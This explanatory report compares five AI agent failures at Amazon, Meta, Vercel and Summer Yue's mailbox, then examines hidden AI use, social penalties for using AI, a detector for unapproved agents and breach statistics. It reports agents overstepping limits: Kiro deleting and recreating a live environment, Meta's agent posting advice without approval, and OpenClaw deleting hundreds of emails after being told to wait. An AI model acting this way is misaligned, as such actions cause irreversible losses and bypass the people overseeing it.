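Companies and journalists have described a few failures of AI agents at work in enough detail to compare them, including five from December 2025 to April 2026. Two happened at Amazon and one at Meta. In the fourth, attackers broke into Vercel, a web hosting company, through an AI tool that an employee had connected to a work account. The fifth involved an agent that a Meta director had connected to her own mailbox.

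How an agent was introduced is only one possible explanation for a failure, so it helps to ask the same questions about each incident: who chose the tool, who set the task, whose permissions the tool used, who noticed the failure and when, who was held responsible, and what changed afterwards. In most of the five incidents, the employer supplied the tool and a worker started it.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

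Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, runs a service called Cost Explorer that shows customers their AWS spending. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer stopped working in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The outage became widely known two months later, when the Financial Times linked it to Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes, sells and uses.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that AWS engineers let Kiro make some changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, though they normally would. One senior AWS employee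 called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual change. It also said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption and that core services such as computing and storage kept working. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that, according to Amazon, the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting.

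| Point in dispute | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Kiro chose the action that caused the outage | The involvement of AI tools was a coincidence |
| Main cause | Engineers let an agent act without a second person's approval | A misconfigured role gave an engineer too much access |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| A second outage | Another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, was involved in one at AWS | No second event affected AWS |

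An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second outage had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so both sides agree that it happened but disagree about where.

The two explanations of the December outage are partly compatible. In both, an engineer had enough access to take down a live service, and nobody else had to approve the change. The misconfigured role explains why the deletion was possible, but not why it happened. An engineer working by hand with the same role could have deleted the environment, but might have chosen a smaller fix. Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment. It also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the settings rather than the product.

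Amazon is right that a serious outage doesn't require an AI agent. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and other services, and Amazon attributed it to a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget.

After the December outage, AWS required peer review for production access and gave staff more training. Proponents of the third view favour controls like peer review because such controls work the same way however the agent was introduced.

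It isn't public who first noticed that Cost Explorer had stopped working. Since no customers asked about it, Amazon's own staff or monitoring systems probably did.

#### Who chose Kiro

Amazon had been steering its engineers towards Kiro for weeks before the outage. In November 2025 two senior executives signed a memo that made Kiro the company's recommended tool, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Under the memo, Amazon would keep supporting tools its engineers already used but did not plan to add more from other companies. In October Amazon had marked OpenAI's Codex "Do Not Use" after an assessment that took about six months.

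Amazon chose the tool, and the engineers chose to let it work on the live system. The agent had this access partly because Amazon had misconfigured the role and partly because its practice was to give agents the engineer's own permissions.

Workers also had some influence over the choice of tool. Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that Amazon later gave in to staff who kept asking for Codex and Anthropic's Claude.

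### Amazon's usage target

Amazon's leaders also set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and tracked adoption closely. Because this goal is for the whole group, Amazon can still meet it if an individual developer declines to use AI, whereas a requirement of 200 queries per person doesn't let anyone opt out.

The pressure on individuals came partly from a leaderboard called Kirorank, which ranked staff by their activity on Kiro, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model processes. HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* describes how some staff responded by giving agents pointless tasks. "Tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as many tokens as possible.

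Amazon told staff that their token counts would not affect performance reviews. But *That doesn’t sound very healthy* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several employees suspected managers were watching the counts anyway, and that one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Another employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. An employer can therefore make AI use a requirement in practice without putting it in writing.

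Amazon later closed the leaderboard, saying it had achieved its purpose of encouraging AI use. Several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, acknowledged the cost and told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". Amazon kept its target of more than 80% but adopted another measure, "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This measure is harder to inflate with pointless tasks, though someone still has to decide which code is useful.

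Meta had a similar leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", which covered about 85,000 workers. They used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of roughly 700 million each. The leaderboard came down after the technology news site The Information reported on it.

Employees built both leaderboards. Amazon says Kirorank was never an approved tool and that the employees who built it wanted to show colleagues how AI could speed up their work. If so, some of the pressure that looked like an employer's mandate came from other workers, though management's target probably made a high rank seem more valuable.

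Padding AI use with pointless tasks could affect safety as well as cost, because each task may still run with the worker's permissions and give the agent another chance to do damage. There is no evidence that this happened in the Cost Explorer outage. Amazon's target shows that the company was pushing AI use at the time, but not that the push caused the outage. The published accounts don't explain why the engineers used Kiro that day. They may simply have thought it was the quickest way to make the changes.

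### Wrong advice from an outdated wiki

Amazon's retail website had four serious failures in one week in early March 2026. During one six-hour failure, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices or their account information. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treadwell, who oversees the site's infrastructure, used a weekly meeting to examine what had gone wrong.

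Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool. An engineer asked the tool for help and followed its inaccurate advice, which it had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that its systems allowed the engineering team's error to have a wider effect than it should have.

Amazon did not identify which incident this was. According to Tom's Hardware, it attributed the longest incident, the six-hour failure, to a faulty code deployment, so the AI tool may not have contributed to that one.

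It is also unclear whether the tool was an agent. Roytburg quotes Amazon as writing that "an agent" inferred the advice, but the statement on Amazon's website refers to "an AI tool". In either case, the tool gave advice, as a chatbot would, and the engineer acted on it. The engineer's permissions therefore mattered more than the tool's.

An engineer who had opened the wiki might have noticed how old the page was. That can be easy to miss in a confident answer based on the page, unless the tool links to it and the engineer looks. Whoever was supposed to keep the wiki up to date also contributed to the failure, although Amazon mentioned only the engineer's error and the systems that let it spread in its explanation.

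#### What the documents said

Press reports suggest that Amazon's staff first saw AI as a larger part of the problem. An internal document prepared for the meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC and the Financial Times saw the documents. The deletion is suggestive, but Amazon could have removed the phrase because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong. Amazon points out that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims.

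Accounts also differ on what changed. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Treadwell told staff senior engineers must now approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and says it fixed the problem and updated its guidance. CNBC found that Treadwell had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site and acknowledged that safeguards for using generative AI were not fully established.

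Amazon's denial would be consistent with extra checks on all changes to critical parts of the site, but not with a rule specifically for AI-assisted changes. Such a rule would give engineers a reason to hide their use of AI if admitting it meant waiting for a senior colleague's approval.

### Meta's "Sev 1" incident

In March 2026 a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The Information reported this based on internal messages and an incident report.

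A second employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and this gave unauthorised staff access to systems containing sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours. Meta classified the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data, and the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

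Meta supplied the agent, and the engineer asked it for an analysis. The agent went beyond that task by posting a public reply. But posting was a small step compared with deleting an environment, and it did no harm until someone acted on the reply.

In these accounts, the agent itself did not give anyone access to the data. The employee who followed its advice presumably made the change with their own access rights. Stricter limits on the agent's data access would therefore not have prevented the incident, but requiring the engineer to approve each post might have.

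Neither route describes the second employee's position well, because they had not decided to use the agent but relied on work that a colleague had delegated to it. The engineer was best placed to check the answer but had no chance to do so before it appeared. The second employee could have checked it but might reasonably have assumed that the engineer already had.

Headlines about the incident, including Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, called the agent "rogue". The word draws attention to the agent's unrequested post and away from the design choices behind it, such as letting the agent post to the forum. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1471* (2026), instead lists Meta among the system's developers and deployers, and also among those it harmed.

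It is unclear who at Meta first noticed the exposure or what the company changed afterwards. The exposure lasted two hours, which suggests that somebody noticed it fairly quickly, but may also mean that it was easy to reverse.

### The Vercel breach

The Vercel incident began with a tool that Vercel had not supplied. In June 2025 Context.ai, a small AI company, released an office suite with agents that could build presentations, documents and spreadsheets and, if users let them, act in other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions.

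Vercel wasn't a customer of Context.ai. The employee chose the tool and could grant it this access because Vercel's settings for Google Workspace, the service it used for office accounts, appear to have allowed it.

In March 2026 Context.ai discovered that someone had broken into its systems. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the office suite. The intruder had probably also stolen some users' access tokens, but Context.ai did not yet know this.

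The attacker used a stolen token to take over the Vercel employee's work account, and from there reached some of Vercel's internal systems. The attacker could then read settings that some customers had stored with Vercel without marking them as sensitive. Such settings can include passwords and keys to other services, so Vercel (2026) told the affected customers to replace them. Vercel found no sign that the attacker had tampered with the software packages it publishes.

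No agent made a mistake in this incident. The attacker needed the access that the employee had given the tool, and that access would have been just as useful if the employee had never given an agent a task. Context.ai shut down the office suite too late to prevent the theft, because the attacker had already taken the tokens.

#### Who found out, and when

Vercel published its first notice on 19 April 2026. A timeline by the security company Trend Micro includes a report that OpenAI warned a Vercel customer on 10 April about a leaked key. The only source for that report is the customer's own account on the social network X, so it is weak evidence that anyone could have caught the breach nine days sooner.

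Context.ai learned about the stolen tokens partly from Vercel. Context.ai had investigated and stopped the intrusion in March but missed the effect on people using the office suite. At first, each company could see only what had happened in its own systems.

Vercel also published an identifier for the tool so that other companies could check whether their staff had connected it. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* reports that Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of the security company Nudge Security, used the identifier to trace the tool to Context.ai. Vercel warned that the theft could have affected hundreds of the tool's users across many organisations. An organisation that didn't know which tools its staff had connected would have had to search for this one.

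#### Who was responsible, and what changed

Vercel traced the breach to Context.ai's security failure, while Context.ai pointed to the permissions the employee had granted and the settings that allowed it. Both accounts can be true, because the attacker needed both the stolen token and the broad access it carried. The use was certainly worker-initiated, but it is unclear whether it was shadow use, because neither company said whether connecting the tool had broken a rule.

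Vercel notified the police, brought in outside investigators and closed the case on 16 October 2026, six months after its first notice. It also gave customers safer default settings and a clearer record of activity in their accounts. These changes make a similar theft less damaging to customers, but the bulletin doesn't mention any new limit on which outside tools Vercel's own staff can connect.

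### Summer Yue's mailbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, the open-source agent, to her own mailbox. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and told it not to do anything until she said so, but it deleted hundreds of messages.

Yue had tested the same arrangement for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software condenses the earlier part, a process called compaction. Yue says her instruction to wait for approval disappeared during compaction.

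She noticed the deletions as they happened but couldn't stop the agent from her phone. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut down its processes there. In this incident, more clearly than in the other four, the person who delegated the task saw the failure in progress. She still lost messages in the time it took her to reach the computer and stop the agent.

Yue chose the tool, granted the access and set the task. She also took the blame, calling it a "rookie mistake" and saying she had become overconfident after the successful trial. Her case suggests that knowing the task, or even knowing about AI, is not enough to delegate safely. The trial was sensible, but the test inbox was too small to trigger the problem.

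She had also tried to reduce the risk by deleting instructions that told the agent to be proactive, but wasn't sure afterwards whether she had missed any. The cause she gives is therefore her best explanation, not an established fact.

Afterwards the agent wrote an apology and reported that it had saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a message in a long conversation, but the model could still fail to follow it. Without permission to delete mail, the agent could not have caused the loss even if the instruction had disappeared.

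People outside Meta used the incident to argue about responsibility. At a technology conference in Barcelona, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, asked how anyone could trust agents with delegated work if Meta's own safety staff had trouble. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reports her warning about companies that escape blame by saying the algorithm did it. After its two incidents, Amazon did nearly the opposite, blaming users and the limits of its systems while defending the AI tools.

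This is also the least clearly work-related of the five cases. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the mailbox was for work or private use, and the incident mainly harmed Yue. If an employee had done the same with a mailbox shared with colleagues, everyone who relied on it could have lost messages.

### What incident reports leave out

An incident becomes public only if someone notices the failure, connects it to AI and tells people outside the organisation. These five cases are therefore a poor sample of agent failures. All of them involve technology companies or their staff, and Amazon and Meta account for four.

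How these incidents became public affects which kinds of incidents are missing from this comparison. People with inside information gave journalists the details of both Amazon incidents and Meta's "Sev 1" incident. Vercel had to warn customers whose credentials were at risk. Yue described her own incident on X, in a post that got nearly 10 million views. Few journalists have sources inside, for example, a building-supplies firm, and a clerk there who secretly used an agent that paid the wrong supplier would have little reason to post about it.

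Mistakes by AI agents that employees use secretly are especially likely to be missing from incident figures. A manager who sees only a clerk's name in the records may blame the clerk for an agent's mistake. The clerk might rather admit to carelessness than to using a forbidden tool. The firm would then record the failure, if at all, as an ordinary human error.

Differences in detection could greatly distort a comparison of failure rates. Suppose workers give 1,000 tasks to agents their employers supplied and 1,000 to agents they keep secret, and 20 tasks go wrong in each group. If firms discover half of the failures with supplied agents but only one in 20 with secret ones, they will know of ten failures in the first group and one in the second. Supplied agents would seem to fail ten times as often, although the true rates are the same.

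The mention of AI can also make a minor failure more newsworthy. The Cost Explorer outage affected one service in one region and prompted no customer inquiries. It would probably have received little coverage if an engineer had deleted the environment by hand. Published reports could therefore overstate how often agents are involved in failures at large technology companies, while missing most failures elsewhere.

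#### Incident databases

Public databases collect these reports, but they depend on the same news coverage. The AI Incident Database's entry on Meta's "Sev 1" incident relies on one article. Its *Incident 1542* (2026), on Yue's mailbox, also relies on one article. An editor created that entry almost four months after the event, so a count of incidents made in the spring would have missed it.

The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from the news and uses AI to write the summaries, which makes it faster but introduces mistakes. Its entry *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", though The Information described an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw. A researcher who relied on that entry could wrongly count the incident as a case of a worker bringing in an outside agent.

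The databases also disagree about what happened to Yue's mail. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of messages, while the AI Incident Database says it tried to delete them. Severity labels are hard to compare because "Sev 1" is the second-highest level at Meta but the highest at Amazon.

Reports of failures also leave out how often agents succeed. To compare the failure rates of the two routes, a researcher would need to know how many tasks workers delegated through each, how many went wrong and how serious the consequences were. The five cases are most useful for showing that particular kinds of failure are possible and sometimes how they happened.

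### How the routes mix

In the AWS outage and Meta's "Sev 1" incident, the employer supplied the tool and a worker decided what to do with it. The retail incident probably fits the same pattern, since the tool drew on an internal wiki. At Vercel, a worker chose the tool but could connect it only because the employer's settings allowed it. Only Yue appears to have single-handedly made all four decisions involved in adopting an agent.

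None of the published accounts describes an employer ordering a worker to give an agent the particular task that went wrong, although Amazon's target came close to requiring AI use in general. Nor do any describe an employer discovering a secret agent because of something the agent did. The five cases therefore can't show whether required use or secret use is more dangerous.

Narrower permissions could have prevented or reduced the harm in the AWS outage, the Vercel breach and the incident with Yue's mailbox. They would not have helped in the retail and Meta incidents, where people used access they already had to act on bad advice, so someone needed to check the advice first.

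| Question | AWS outage | Amazon retail incident | Meta "Sev 1" incident | Vercel breach | Yue's mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tool? | Amazon recommended it | Probably Amazon | Meta supplied it | A Vercel employee | Yue |
| Who set the task? | Engineers | An engineer | An engineer, who did not ask for a public post | The employee connected the tool, and an attacker misused its access | Yue |
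| Whose permissions mattered? | The engineer's, which were broader than intended | The engineer's | Probably those of the colleague who followed the advice | The employee's | Yue's |
| Who noticed, and when? | Unclear, but probably Amazon | Unclear, but Amazon reviewed it within days or weeks | Unclear, but the exposure lasted nearly two hours | Vercel gave notice on 19 April, after the theft of tokens in March or earlier | Yue, during the deletions |
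| Who or what got the blame? | User error, according to Amazon; the agent and missing approval, according to the Financial Times's sources | User error and systems that let it spread, according to Amazon | The agent, in headlines | Context.ai's security, according to Vercel; broad permissions and Vercel's settings, according to Context.ai | Yue blamed herself |
| What changed? | Mandatory peer review and training | New guidance; reports of a new approval rule are disputed | Unclear | Safer defaults for Vercel's customers; Context.ai had already closed the product | The agent reported saving a rule to ask first |

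## Who notices when an agent fails

Of the five incidents, only the one involving Summer Yue's mailbox has a clear first witness, because Yue watched the agent delete her messages. Published accounts of the other four do not establish who first noticed a problem.

Workers can notice an agent's failure in its output, organisations can notice it in their logs, and customers or other outsiders can notice its effects. How an agent enters a workplace changes what each of them can see and whether the worker has a reason to keep quiet about a failure.

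### Three observers

| Observer | Agent the worker keeps secret | Agent the employer deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Sees the output and knows an agent produced it, but may not want to report a mistake | Sees the output only if the process still includes a person |
| Organisation | Sees changes in its own systems under the worker's name, but not the agent's instructions or steps | Can see each step, if it keeps logs and someone reads them |
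| Customer or outsider | Sees the effect and complains to a firm that doesn't know about the agent | Sees the effect and complains to a firm that can trace it to the agent |

These observers tend to notice different mistakes. If the clerk's agent pays for goods that never arrived, the clerk may remember that the delivery is late, while the payment looks ordinary in the log. If the agent makes the same small error for thirty clerks, the pattern is easier to find in a central log. A supplier will soon ask about a missing payment but has less reason to call after receiving the same payment twice.

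When an employer deploys agents, good logs are possible but not guaranteed. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that the accounts and credentials agents use often carry high privileges and can be hard to list and monitor. Fewer than half of the breached organisations in IBM's research were securing such accounts.

A worker who uses a permitted agent openly is better placed to notice failures than either column of the table suggests. The worker still knows the task, sees the output, and can ask a colleague or the IT department about a strange result. Whether failures get noticed may therefore depend more on secrecy than on who chose the agent.

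### Why workers hide AI use

Workers may hide an agent simply because their employer forbids it. But some workers also hide AI use that their employer allows, partly because they expect other people to think less of them.

People who expect to be judged for using AI at work are often right. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to doubt their competence and motivation, and others did. These judgements also affected how participants assessed job candidates.

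In an earlier poster by the same researchers, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), employees expected to seem lazier, less diligent and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. Observers did rate AI users worse than both employees who had other help and those who had none. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users less often. A clerk whose manager doesn't use AI may therefore have the most to lose by mentioning an agent.

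Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed reviewers identical code and changed only the description of how an engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* notes that employees may hide their AI use. If a hidden agent then makes a mistake, its user has to admit to using AI in order to report it.

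The penalty could be weaker when the employer deploys the agent. If everyone in the accounts department has the same agent, using it reveals little about any one clerk. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of reactions to colleagues' AI-assisted performance, argues that whether someone uses AI becomes a weaker cue as the tools become standard. But *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* suggests that coworkers may judge AI users harshly even in organisations that encourage AI. Colleagues can also still compare how heavily each person relies on the tool.

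### An experiment with visible AI use

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025), a researcher at Northwestern University, tested what happens when everyone has the same AI and an evaluator can see how much each person relies on it. The study hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online job marketplace. One later withdrew their data, leaving 449.

The job took about 30 minutes and paid $10. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Workers chose a category for each image before seeing an AI recommendation. If the two differed, they could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. The instructions gave the AI's true accuracy, which was 85%.

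Workers had a reason to make a good impression. A human resources specialist would score them, and Almog planned to invite 30% of them back at double the pay. Almog randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups and told them what the specialist would see:

- **Private (150 workers):** the worker's final accuracy.
- **Public (150 workers):** final accuracy and how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.
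- **Public with reassurance (149 workers):** the same as the public group. Almog also told these workers that the specialist knew all candidates had good records and had passed a careful screening.

Workers followed the AI less when the specialist could see them doing so, and their accuracy fell. They had little obvious reason to avoid the AI, because workers in every group knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurately they would do the same AI-assisted task again.

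| Measure | Private group | Both public groups |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The drops in switching and final accuracy were statistically significant at the 1% level. The small difference in accuracy before the AI's answer was not significant, although workers in the public groups spent about two seconds longer on each first choice.

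There was no sign that these workers had become better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Almog tested this with a simulation that randomly reversed 14% of the private group's switches. The AI then improved accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points in the public groups. The drop in reliance therefore had about the same effect as rejecting extra recommendations at random.

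Reassurance made no significant difference. Switching fell by 4.0 percentage points in the public group and 4.6 in the group with reassurance. In a later questionnaire, workers often said that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

#### How a penalty changes the decision

Almog describes the choice with a simple model. Let p be a worker's confidence that their own answer is right, and κ the probability that the AI's answer is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch when:

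p ≤ κ

If the worker expects an evaluator to penalise reliance on AI, the rule becomes:

p ≤ κ − λ

Here λ is the size of the penalty, measured in accuracy. For example, if λ is 0.1, ten extra switches count as much as one extra wrong answer.

Almog then asked 93 returning workers from the public groups, who had been afraid to show their own reliance on AI, to score 20 profiles each. They could earn more if the people they scored highly later answered accurately. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, while an extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36 points.

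If workers expected a penalty of that size, λ would be 0.36. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the threshold for switching would fall from 0.85 to 0.49. A worker who was 60% sure of an answer would keep it, even though the AI's was more likely to be right. This calculation only illustrates the model, since workers may have expected a larger or smaller penalty.

Almog also looked at what workers feared heavy AI use would signal to employers. After the images, each worker chose a strength for Almog to mention in feedback that future employers on Upwork could read. In the private group, 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8% of the public groups, who knew the feedback would also show whether their AI use was above average. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because Almog also reminded the public groups that heavy AI use might worry future employers.

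#### What this means for monitoring

The experiment covered a short job in which the employer supplied an AI that only gave advice, so it did not test agents or shadow use. Relying less on the AI reduced accuracy because the AI was more accurate than any worker's unaided first answers. The same reluctance could prevent mistakes if an AI were less reliable than its user.

Even so, the result points to a problem with monitoring agents. If the clerk's manager can see how many of the agent's invoice matches the clerk accepts, the clerk might reject some correct matches to look careful, and the log would make the agent seem less reliable than it is. Or the clerk might do part of the work with a private agent, which the firm's log would not cover. A usage target can distort the log in the opposite direction, as Amazon's leaderboard did.

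Almog suggests that organisations could make individual choices less visible or present reliance on AI as a sign of adaptability. Less visibility could encourage honest use, but someone investigating why the agent paid a forged invoice may need records of those choices. As a compromise, organisations could keep a full log for investigating failures and not use it to judge staff. This would work only if staff believed that promise, and some Amazon employees doubted a similar assurance about their token counts.

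### Finding hidden agents

To find agents it doesn't know about, a firm has to look for traces of them on its computers and network, because logs of approved agents won't show them. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis published a test of Agent Detector, a program they built to find unapproved agents on Windows computers.

Agents are hard to detect because they behave much like other software. An agent connects to an online service and runs commands, as do many tools that programmers use to install and build software. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but connect to different services, only one of which provides an AI model. A detector that looks only at behaviour must flag both twins or neither.

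Agent Detector therefore uses both behaviour and identity to find agents. It looks for programs that both connect to a known AI service and run commands, and it checks settings, installed software and traces of past use. It doesn't read the content of anyone's work.

The test used 12 imitation agents, which reproduced the traces an agent leaves without making real requests to a model. It also used nine ordinary programs and tasks, including three behavioural twins. Canale and Soulis ran each one five times on one workstation and compared Agent Detector with two rules based on behaviour alone. The table shows how many each method flagged in most runs.

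| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | Ordinary programs wrongly flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower behavioural rule | 9 | 4 |
| Broader behavioural rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, which supports the argument that behaviour isn't enough. Agent Detector's perfect score is less informative. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and Canale and Soulis had corrected the program after seeing how earlier versions did on the same test. Detecting all 12 agents is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. Canale and Soulis say the test is too small to rank the detectors.

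The timing also favoured Agent Detector, because each scan came within seconds of the agent starting, whereas in normal use the program scans once an hour. Canale and Soulis also scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that worked intermittently, and found it 15 times. The program can also miss agents that run only briefly, use services it doesn't recognise or run in places it can't monitor.

Finding an agent also doesn't reveal its mistakes. The building-supplies firm could learn from a scan that the clerk runs an unapproved agent, but not that the agent paid the wrong supplier. A program that a scan shows as active may be a background service that nobody is using.

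When Agent Detector finds an agent, it shows the user a notice about the firm's AI policy, which the user has to acknowledge. It doesn't block the agent, but even a notice could lead a clerk who worries about seeming lazy to use a personal device instead. Hourly scans also build up a record of when each person works with an agent, so Canale and Soulis advise employers to decide in advance how long to keep the results and who may see them.

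#### When agents leave other tools behind

Some of the scripts and automated tasks that agents create may themselves use AI to create more. Canale and Soulis model the number of such unapproved tools, X, from one month to the next:

X next month = (1 − δ + σφ) × X this month + ρ × A

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | Share of the tools that the firm removes or staff abandon each month |
| φ | Share of the tools that are themselves agents |
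| σ | New tools that each of those agents creates per month |
| ρ | New tools that each user of an unapproved agent creates per month |
| A | Number of people using unapproved agents |

If σφ is larger than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially, even if no more people start using agents. In one illustration, each user creates a tool every two months and σφ is 0.10. If 5% of tools disappear each month, the number keeps growing. If the firm raises that share to 15%, the number settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10), or ten tools per employee.

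These numbers are invented, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ. The growth is also built into the model, which ignores limits such as staff running out of useful things to automate. But a forgotten script is hard to oversee even if such scripts never multiply, because the worker no longer looks at its output and the firm has no log of it. A customer may be the first to notice an error.

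### What breach figures show

The Ponemon Institute carries out a yearly study of data breaches, which IBM sponsors and publishes. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covered 600 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 20% reported a security incident involving shadow AI, and another 11% were unsure. The report also shows who identified the breaches.

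| Who identified the breach | Breaches involving shadow AI | All breaches |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's security teams and tools | 57% | 50% |
| An outside party with no harmful intent | 31% | 31% |
| The attacker | 12% | 19% |

Organisations seem to notice breaches involving shadow AI slightly better than other breaches, possibly because of how breaches are classified. A breach counts as involving shadow AI only if somebody discovered the AI, which is more likely in an organisation with a good security team. If the team never found the clerk's private agent, the breach would appear only in the right-hand column. The categories also don't separately count workers who reported a problem themselves.

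Organisations relied on well-meaning outsiders for almost a third of these discoveries. Breaches involving shadow AI took an average of 247 days to identify and contain, six days longer than breaches overall.

IBM's 2026 *Cost of a Data Breach Report* covered 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Incidents involving shadow AI rose to 43%, and these breaches cost $5.39 million on average, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The average for all breaches was $4.99 million (IBM, 2026).

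Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43% as a share of security incidents, while ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) describes it as a share of the organisations studied. The second description is probably right, because the 2025 study asked each organisation whether it had experienced such an incident.

#### Why the figures don't show cause

The $400,000 difference in 2026 does not show that hidden AI added that much to the cost of a breach. An organisation with poor security might both fail to notice private AI tools and take longer to contain an attack. Causation could also run partly the other way, because an expensive breach usually gets a more thorough investigation, which is more likely to uncover hidden AI.

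The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. In the 2025 edition, breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with high levels of shadow AI than at those with little or none. But when IBM compared shadow AI with the global average, the difference was about $200,000. IBM analysed each of 30 factors in isolation, so neither figure separates the effect of shadow AI from that of other factors, such as a complicated computer system.

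The study also cannot show whether hidden AI makes a breach more likely, because every organisation in it had suffered one. ComplexDiscovery points out that the sample was not random, the organisations described their own failures, and the researchers estimated costs rather than taking them from financial records. IBM also sells security products.

The rise from 20% to 43% could reflect wider use of AI, differences between the two samples or greater awareness of the problem. More frequent audits probably don't explain it, because the share of organisations that regularly audited for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%. The 2025 figure covered only organisations with an AI policy, 37% of the total, so most of the organisations were not auditing regularly.

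All these figures cover any kind of AI, including chatbots. They count security breaches, so they would not include an agent that pays the wrong supplier.

### Whether staff report failures

A worker who notices a failure still has to tell someone who can act on it. A clerk who uses an agent secretly would have to admit to using it. The clerk could instead correct the payment by hand and say nothing, which would fix that error but leave the firm unaware that more errors might follow.

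When an employer requires the agent, a clerk can report its failures without admitting to unauthorized use, which is an advantage of deployment by the employer. But the clerk may have other reasons to stay silent. The manager who would hear the complaint may have chosen the agent, and colleagues may think the clerk can't use it properly. The clerk may also assume that somebody is already reading the logs.

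The experiments by Almog and by Reif and colleagues measure what people think of workers who use AI, not of workers who criticise it, so they don't show how strong these reasons are. Someone who reports a fault might even gain a reputation for careful checking.

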